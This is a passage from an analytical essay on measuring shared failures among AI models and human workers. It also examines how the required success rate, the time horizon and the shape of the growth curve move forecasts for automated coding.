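*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation and analyses ordinary tests and edge cases separately. It compares programs by twelve models on 224 problems and still finds many more shared failures than expected by chance. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs all came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain possible with independent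 failures.

An evaluator who adjusts for item difficulty also has to decide whether that means difficulty for AI models or for people. If an item counts as hard because AI models fail it, adjusting for difficulty removes the correlation the evaluator set out to measure. Kohli avoided this by ranking items by how much the human annotators disagreed. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar human difficulty, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. He used only three difficulty levels, which is crude, but most of the AI judges' shared failures don't seem to come from items that people also find hard.

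This correction helps to explain why judges fail together and to predict whether adding a person would help, but it doesn't improve the panel. A buyer who wants to know how much nine AI opinions are worth should put the uncorrected correlation into the formula, because two judges that fail on the same hard item can't correct each other's errors, whatever made the item hard.

Models can also appear to fail together when the answer key is wrong. On seven questions in Bradley's data, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct, so the models' answer was at least as good as the official one.

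Flawed questions are rare. Fortuna and Bertalanič's audit flagged 5.5% of their answer key as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%. But flawed questions are concentrated among the items where agreement looks most suspicious, so those items are worth checking first. Among Manrique and colleagues' ten hardest legal questions, two referred to a government resolution that the models hadn't received, one concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Only some of the ten therefore test the models' understanding of the law.

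### How heavily shared failures should count

The main argument for giving shared failures extra weight is that they defeat the usual safeguards. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two separately written programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Neither safeguard works if both programs make the same mistake, because their results still agree. Knight and Leveson cite a report that about half of Europe's redundant software systems contained common faults. They also mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three copies of a system.

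Shared failures can also affect the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, and human recruiters would have consistently rejected them too. The rest could apply to all 20 firms and be judged in much the same way each time.

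But failures that repeat are easier to predict. A law firm that had read Manrique and colleagues' list could send a lawyer every question about a very recent ruling or a document the AI hasn't seen, without knowing in advance whether the AI would get it wrong. Disagreement within a panel can also help decide which items to send to people. Kohli's nine judges were split on 681 of the 1,000 items, which included 251 of the majority's 280 errors. Sending the split items to people would catch nearly 90% of the errors, but people would have to review about two thirds of all items, and the 29 unanimous errors would still get through.

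A developer can also fix a shared failure once for every copy of a model, whereas people with different bad habits each need a separate correction. The geometric mistake in Ron and colleagues' experiment would probably disappear from most programs if the instructions explained the smallest circle properly. However, many of a model's errors have no single cause to fix. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to correct the models' general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. This removed the overall bias but left the errors specific to each question as large as before.

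How far this offsets the danger depends mostly on how quickly someone notices the fault. In the insurance example, one bad day causes 1,000 errors, as many as the human workers make in 100 days. If the developer fixes the fault that evening and no new one appears, the AI has made fewer errors in total from the 101st day onwards. If the fault runs for ten days before anyone spots it, it causes 10,000 errors, as many as the human workers make in 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years.

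When someone checks work promptly and can redo it, shared failures matter little beyond their effect on average performance. They matter much more when mistakes are found late or can't be undone, as in a medical screening programme or the software that controls an aircraft. In those cases, an evaluator should report performance on the worst plausible day as well as the average day. Some forecasters favour raising the required success rate because AI skills are uneven, but this makes bad days less frequent without making them less severe.

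### Scoring both sides item by item

Most human baselines can't support this check, which requires the same people to attempt many of the same items. In METR's suite and ARC-AGI-2, for example, each person attempted only some of the tasks. An evaluator who wants to compare shared failures has to plan for this overlap before recruiting anyone.

1. Give the same items to several people, several different models and several copies of each model. Record every answer, including the wrong ones, because a list of passes and failures can't show whether two failures were the same mistake.

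2. Have an expert check the items on which nearly everyone, human or AI, gave the same "wrong" answer. Do this before calculating anything, and apply the same corrections to both sides.

3. Calculate the correlation between people, between models, between copies of one model, and between people and models. The last of these matters most to an employer who plans to have staff review the AI's work. If people and the AI fail on the same items, the reviewers will miss much of what they are there to catch.

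4. Repeat the calculation within groups of items of similar difficulty. To avoid explaining away the result, rate the difficulty using people who aren't part of the comparison.

5. Report single-attempt and combined results together, for equal numbers of people and AI attempts. That means the average, the vote, the share of items that at least one member solved and the share that all of them solved, each next to what independent errors and blind guessing would have produced.

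Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these correlations when both sides are accurate. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Beyond accuracy* (2020) points out that nearly all the information is in the few errors.

The number of items therefore has to grow as the systems improve. On 300 tasks, two workers with a 1% error rate would make about three errors each and, if their errors were independent, would share 0.03 errors on average. A single shared failure would suggest that the errors were correlated, but it couldn't show whether the correlation was 0.1 or 0.5. Knight and Leveson needed a million inputs to study programs that almost never failed, which was practical only because a computer marked the answers.

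## Choosing the required success rate and turning it into a date

Whether an AI that fails one job in five is worth using for a given kind of work depends on how much damage an undetected error does, how much work it takes to check the result, and how likely a second attempt is to succeed after the first has failed. An employer can often estimate these for a particular job, but forecasters have to pick one success rate for a whole occupation, and the dates they publish depend partly on that choice.

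### What sets the bar

As an invented example, suppose a person charges $400 for a job and one AI attempt costs $10. If checking the result costs $30 and a person takes over whenever the AI fails, the employer pays $40 for every job plus $400 for every failure. Trying the AI first is then cheaper than hiring the person from the start if the AI succeeds more than 40/400 = 10% of the time. If checking costs $300 because the checker has to redo most of the work, the AI has to succeed more than 310/400 ≈ 78% of the time.

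If nobody checks the AI's work, the required success rate depends on how much an error costs. Using the AI saves $390 per job, so if each error costs $20,000, the employer breaks even at a failure rate of 390/20,000, or about 2%. The AI must therefore succeed on about 98% of jobs to break even.

| How the employer uses the AI | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Checks each result for $30 | 10% |
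| Checks each result for $300 | 78% |
| Doesn't check, and an error costs $1,000 | 61% |
| Doesn't check, and an error costs $20,000 | 98% |

The last two rows assume that the person never makes the same error. If people make that error 1% of the time, the AI in the last row can fail 3% of the time. METR's bar of 98% or more is for tasks like the one in the last row, where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify.

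After a failure, another $40 attempt is worth making if it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The average success rate doesn't determine that chance. If an AI has an independent 50% chance on every attempt and the employer retries until it succeeds, a job costs $80 on average. If the AI always solves the same half of the jobs, retries never help, and the best policy is to try once and give the job to a person if the AI fails, which costs $240 on average. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that failures at the 50% horizon come mostly from differences between tasks, which would put real systems closer to the $240 case.

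A low success rate can be enough in research when good results are easy to recognise. If an AI tries a hundred changes to a program and three make it faster, its success rate is only 3%, but a speed test can identify those three with almost no effort. Greenblatt points out that in most research at AI companies, either the experiments are expensive to run or someone needs good judgment to choose them and interpret the results. A 3% success rate would be far too low if each attempt tied up a large cluster for a week.

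A success rate also gives no credit for partial results. Greenblatt set AI agents to work on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code quality was poor and some features were missing. An evaluator who scored the projects as pass or fail might have recorded two failures.

### Why *AI 2027* asked for 80%

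Lifland and Jurkovic had to choose a required success rate for their superhuman coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. They started with an AI exactly as skilled and well-rounded as those programmers. They argue that it would need a success rate somewhat below 50% on tasks like METR's, because the human times it has to match come only from successful attempts.

They add that the distribution of human times could lower the figure further. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is about 55 minutes, and only one of the three finishes within that time.

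METR's own human results would lower the required success rate much more than "somewhat". On tasks of four and a half hours, the fitted curve gives baseliners a success rate of only 36%. If about half of those who succeed finish within the recorded time, an AI would need a success rate of about 18% to match their skill. That is surely too low, since many baseliners gave up for reasons unrelated to skill, but it shows how much the starting point depends on how hard people try.

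Lifland and Jurkovic argued for a higher required success rate because AI skills are uneven. They guessed that a 2025 system with a 40% success rate would reach only 45–50% if it could take ten times as long. People who miss a deadline often finish late, whereas this AI would never finish most of the jobs it missed. A company needs those jobs done too, so they thought the required rate for such systems might have to be over 90%.

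They applied similar reasoning to RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems. An AI could match the best person's average score there by doing very well on some problems and badly on others. But there is less room to score above the best person than below, so the AI would have to score higher than that person on more than half the problems to offset its low scores. They guessed that the required share was 60%.

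Lifland and Jurkovic then lowered the required success rate from 90% to 80%, because they expect a superhuman coder to be much better than the AI of 2025 at planning and correcting its own mistakes. Their figures allow a rough test of that change. Extra time raises the success rate from 40% to 45–50%, so it turns between a twelfth and a sixth of failures into successes. At that rate, an AI with a 90% success rate would still fail at 8 or 9 jobs in 100 after extra time, and one with an 80% success rate would still fail at 17 or 18. For the second AI to fail at as few jobs as the first, extra time would have to turn more than half of its failures into successes.

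Later evidence on this is mixed. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, the extra runs solved about a quarter of the problems that a single run failed. Greenblatt finds that AI recovers from its mistakes far better on software that is easy to test, because it can write tests, see what is broken and keep fixing it. He also finds that AI's judgment is still poor in many areas and is improving more slowly than its other skills. So requiring an 80% success rate looks reasonable for well-specified programming, but 90% seems safer for work where nobody can write the tests.

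Lifland and Jurkovic call their figure highly uncertain and say they chose it partly because METR already published 80% horizons. They kept it fixed in their simulation because a change in the required success rate can also be expressed as a change in the required horizon. If a model's 50% horizon is always five times its 80% horizon, requiring 80% on one-month tasks is the same as requiring 50% on five-month tasks. Judging how strict a forecast is therefore requires knowing both its success rate and its horizon.

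### From a success rate to a delay

The delay caused by a stricter success rate is the number of doublings between the two horizons multiplied by the doubling time. If *D* is the doubling time, *h*₅₀ the 50% horizon and *h*ₚ the horizon at the required success rate *p*,

delay = *D* × log₂(*h*₅₀/*h*ₚ)

If *R* is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, METR's logistic curve gives

log₂(*h*₅₀/*h*ₚ) = log₂ *R* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / ln 4

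When *R* is 5, moving from 50% to 80% takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings, from 50% to 90% takes 3.7, and from 50% to 99% takes 7.7. The next table also shows the ratios for Claude Mythos Preview (4) and Claude Opus 4.5 (10.7).

| Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | Doubling time | Delay for 80% | Delay for 90% | Delay for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 4 months | 9 months | 15 months | 31 months |
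| 10.7 | 4 months | 14 months | 22 months | 45 months |
| 4 | 7 months | 14 months | 22 months | 46 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 16 months | 26 months | 54 months |
| 10.7 | 7 months | 24 months | 38 months | 79 months |

The 99% column is an extrapolation, since METR has far too few tasks to measure a horizon at that level. The choice of curve alone could shift the date by more than a year. The Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate. Closing that gap would take another 4.3 doublings, or 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

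The table also assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. Lifland and Jurkovic report that from 2019 to 2025 the 80% horizon doubled about every 7.5 months and the 50% horizon about every 7 months. Over ten doublings, that difference adds another five months to the delay.

To get a date, the forecaster also needs a starting point and a required horizon. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon and 5.4 from its 80% horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months from May 2026, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in about June 2027 and at 80% in about February 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the dates are about April 2028 and June 2029.

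### What forecasters have required

Published forecasts mostly use 80%, but they combine it with very different horizons:

| Forecaster | Requirement at 80% success | What it is meant to show | Median or projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 10 years | Superhuman coder | 2027 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 1.5 months | Superhuman coder | 2027 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 1 month | AI research may start to speed up substantially | About 2029 |
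| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 1 year | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 8 hours | The success rate itself | 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 8 hours | The success rate itself | 2028 |

(The 2027 dates come from the version of the *AI 2027* model that extends the time-horizon trend. Lifland and Jurkovic's overall medians were 2030 and 2028.)

Lifland estimated that an AI would need a horizon of about six months on a company's real work, timed against the best people with strong incentives. He then raised this requirement to ten years for METR's kind of task, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and its baseliners are slower than a company's own engineers. The ten-year figure therefore doesn't mean that he thinks programmers work on ten-year tasks. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

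Jurkovic gave more weight to the baseliners' own horizon of about 90 minutes. If skilled people do no better than that, an AI might overtake them at many coding tasks well before it reaches a horizon of months. He also thought that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate much of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

Greenblatt used a one-month time horizon at 80% success as a marker in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, about 8.6 doublings short of a working month. He expected a doubling every 170 days, which put the marker four years away. At 50% success, GPT-5 was only 6.2 doublings short, so requiring 80% accounted for about 14 months of the four years.

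Reaching the marker wouldn't mean that AI had replaced the researchers. Greenblatt's median estimate was that fully automating research engineering would take about two more years, with perhaps another 3 to 18 months before AI could do all AI research. He required a much shorter horizon than Lifland did but added a separate delay for the remaining difficulties, so comparing his one month with Lifland's ten years overstates how much they disagreed.

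By 2026 Greenblatt thought a single horizon was a poor summary of what AI could do. He expected that by the end of the year, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If the 50% horizon is one working year and the 90% horizon is one working day, they differ by a factor of 250, or eight doublings. On the logistic curve with a ratio of 5, the two horizons are fewer than four doublings apart.

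The gap may be so wide partly because these tasks vary so much. An AI can build many large programs by fixing one failed test after another, but Greenblatt notes that this works less well for programs that depend on clever algorithms or on many machines working together. Success on the first kind could raise the 50% horizon to years while failures on the second kept the 90% horizon short. He also thinks the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks is already growing faster than exponentially, so we can't simply multiply the eight doublings by four months.

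The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI companies will have an automated coder, instead of a superhuman one. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, cut the 80% time horizon he requires for this from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

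For Kokotajlo, the change in doubling time probably mattered more than the change in the requirement. With steady exponential growth, going from three years to one saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Getting from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes to one working year takes about 12 doublings, and saving a month and a half on each brings the date forward by 18 months. (His actual model includes other sources of acceleration, so both savings would be smaller there.)

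Lifland writes on the AI Futures Project's blog that his date is later than Kokotajlo's partly because he thinks an automated coder needs a higher success rate and has to handle longer tasks. They also disagree about how to measure the length of a task that many people do in parallel, a problem that Greenblatt's relay definition addresses.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, has the easiest target in the table. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon was already one doubling short of the target. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, AI would reach eight hours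 before the end of 2026. The experts' date makes sense only if they expected progress to slow drastically or didn't trust the measured horizons.

### A growth curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic both got 2027 from the time-horizon model even though one required a horizon about 80 times as long as the other. The shape of the growth curve explains much of this. They gave a 40–45% chance to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

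4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 months

On this curve, AI reaches every finite horizon within 45 months. The required horizon therefore hardly affects the date. These are the times from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
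|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

With steady growth, Lifland's requirement takes more than two years longer to reach than Jurkovic's. With superexponential growth, it takes about eight months longer.

The blogger and computational physicist titotal attacked the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that otherwise defends forecasting with imperfect models, notes that much of the critique concerns this curve. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the simulation. titotal wants a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a record of fitting data before anyone acts on its predictions,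 and thinks this one has neither.

The *AI 2027* team replied that their model was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it let other people find its faults and improve it. Lifland had already revised it in May 2025 after criticism from another reader. His median from the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. titotal thought the new version answered some of the objections but not most.

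Lifland measured how much each revision moved the median. A better treatment of diminishing returns in software research moved it the most, by 13 months. Making superexponential growth less likely at first and more likely as horizons lengthen moved it another five months. None of the listed revisions changed the required success rate.

titotal's objection to the curve is a good one. A forecast should be sensitive to what it is forecasting, and a curve on which a 1,200-year horizon arrives a year after a six-week one makes the requirement almost irrelevant. There are reasons to expect some acceleration, such as the argument that an AI able to notice and correct its own mistakes can keep going on a task of any length. But those reasons don't determine whether each doubling should be 10% faster than the last, or 3%, or when the acceleration should begin.

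The later model from the AI Futures Project has the same weakness. It includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the previous one, and very little data is available for choosing that number. METR warned in its January note that changing it alone moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo know each other's arguments well, yet Greenblatt gives a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would double the average pace before AI reached the one-month marker, and Kokotajlo gives 35%.

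Greenblatt's own dates show the same effect. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* calculated that an 80% horizon that doubled every 125 days would reach one month in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had projected in 2025. Yet Greenblatt had brought his median date for full automation forward by two years. He replied that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself, and an earlier start to superexponential growth.

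In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today and would be 20 with an automated coder, and he expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. Growing that excess from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

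This method doesn't need a required success rate, because failures already reduce the uplift. But it depends heavily on a starting value that is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since it comes from a METR study whose result METR thinks was too low. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Under his other assumptions, a starting value of 1.04 puts the automated coder 44 months away, and a value of 4 puts it 13 months away. The group found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which it takes as mildly encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices. Their dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

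### Short tasks that nobody has automated

Another objection is that the horizons are misleading because AI hasn't taken over even the short tasks. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still write their own emails when AI supposedly had a one-hour horizon. Part of his answer was that the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, from one hour at 50% to about 15 minutes at 80%, and to under a minute at 99% if the logistic curve holds that far. Ho thinks real tasks often need 95% or more, although he admits he doesn't know the right figure in general.

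He rejects the reply that METR's baseliners often failed too, because many of those failures came from boredom or the pay scheme. That is a fair reason not to hold AI to the baseliners' success rate, but it doesn't establish that the bar should be 95%. The right bar depends on how much harm errors do and how much work it takes to check for them. For example, someone who reads every email before sending it can use an AI that gets one draft in three wrong.

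Ho's other two reasons weaken forecasts more. Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and METR's tasks contain all the information needed to do them. Ho's own emails involved requests for feedback, advice or a follow-up to an earlier conversation, and an AI without his memory and preferences would often get these wrong even if it wrote reliably. Raising the required success rate on METR's tasks from 80% to 99% doesn't account for this missing context, because an AI could pass all of them and still not know what Ho had promised someone in conversation.

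The formula now gives Claude Mythos Preview a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. If reliability had been the main obstacle, AI should by now be close to taking over most ten-minute software tasks that come with full instructions, though the same wouldn't necessarily be true of the emails.

### What moves the date most

This example provides a baseline for changing one assumption at a time. Claude Mythos Preview had a four-hour horizon at an 80% success rate in May 2026. If the requirement is one working year (2,000 hours) at the same success rate, and the horizon doubles every four months, AI will meet it 36 months later, in May 2029.

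| Change to the forecast | Months needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | |
| Require 50% success | 28 | 8 earlier |
| Require 90% success | 41 | 5 later |
| Require 99% success | 54 | 18 later |
| Require a horizon of one month | 22 | 14 earlier |
| Require a horizon of ten years | 49 | 13 later |
| Horizon doubles every seven months | 63 | 27 later |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 25 | 11 earlier |
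| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 54 | 18 later |

Requiring a 90% success rate instead of 50% moves the forecast date by about 13 months. Requiring a horizon of ten years instead of one month moves it by about 28 months, and a 10% change in the doubling time with each doubling, in either direction, moves it by about 30 months. The effect of the trend's shape also grows with the number of doublings, which is how one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move a date by 22 years. For forecasts of automated coding, the trend's shape matters most, followed by its current speed and the required horizon. The success rate matters least unless the forecaster requires something like 99%.

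The type of task can also matter more than the success rate. Greenblatt estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. If horizons double every four months, the 20-fold difference equals about 17 months of progress, and the two- to threefold difference equals four to six months.

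### Office work, where the success rate matters more

The choice of success rate matters least only because METR's curves are steep: success falls so quickly with task length that a few doublings of the time horizon are enough to raise the success rate on a task from 50% to 80%. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a much flatter curve for ordinary text-based work. They gave 41 models more than 12,000 examples of tasks from an official US list of what each occupation does, and had people with experience of the work rate the answers. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in their analysis of METR's data.

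On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from about 60% success in mid-2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In log-odds, that is a gain of about 0.35 a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 80% (a gain of 1.39) takes almost four years, going from 50% to 90% takes about six, and going from 50% to 99% takes about thirteen. On METR's tasks, with a ratio of 5 and a doubling every four months, the corresponding delays were 9, 15 and 31 months.

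Mertens and colleagues also varied the quality that counted as success. In each case the answer had to be usable without any edits.

| Required quality | Success rate across all models tested | Projected for the best models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

The ranges cover tasks of different lengths. Even the highest figure, 97%, is below the 98% bar for unchecked work where errors are expensive. Mertens and colleagues project near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035. They regard all these dates as somewhat early, because they assume that recent progress will continue, and growth in computing power may not. They also warn that a different curve could give quite different dates at very high success rates, although the one alternative they tried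 gave similar results.

The flat curve could partly reflect how Mertens and colleagues collected the data. Every task had to fit in a written prompt, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, so a "two-week" task may have left out much of what makes two weeks of work difficult. Random disagreement between raters also flattens a curve, because it pulls both high and low success rates towards the middle. For errors in the stated task lengths to explain the difference from METR's data, the lengths would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible.

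A flat curve also makes the doubling time a bad measure of progress. A tiny rise in success rates moves the point where the curve crosses 60% or 70% a long way to the right, so the time horizon seems to jump. Mertens and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.8 months in their first version, from March 2026, and 2.7 months in July, with more data and a slightly flatter curve. The estimated yearly gain in success rates fell slightly between the two versions, from 8–11 percentage points to 7.9–10, although the doubling times alone would suggest that AI was improving about 40% faster than first estimated. For this kind of work, a forecaster should extrapolate the success rate rather than the time horizon.
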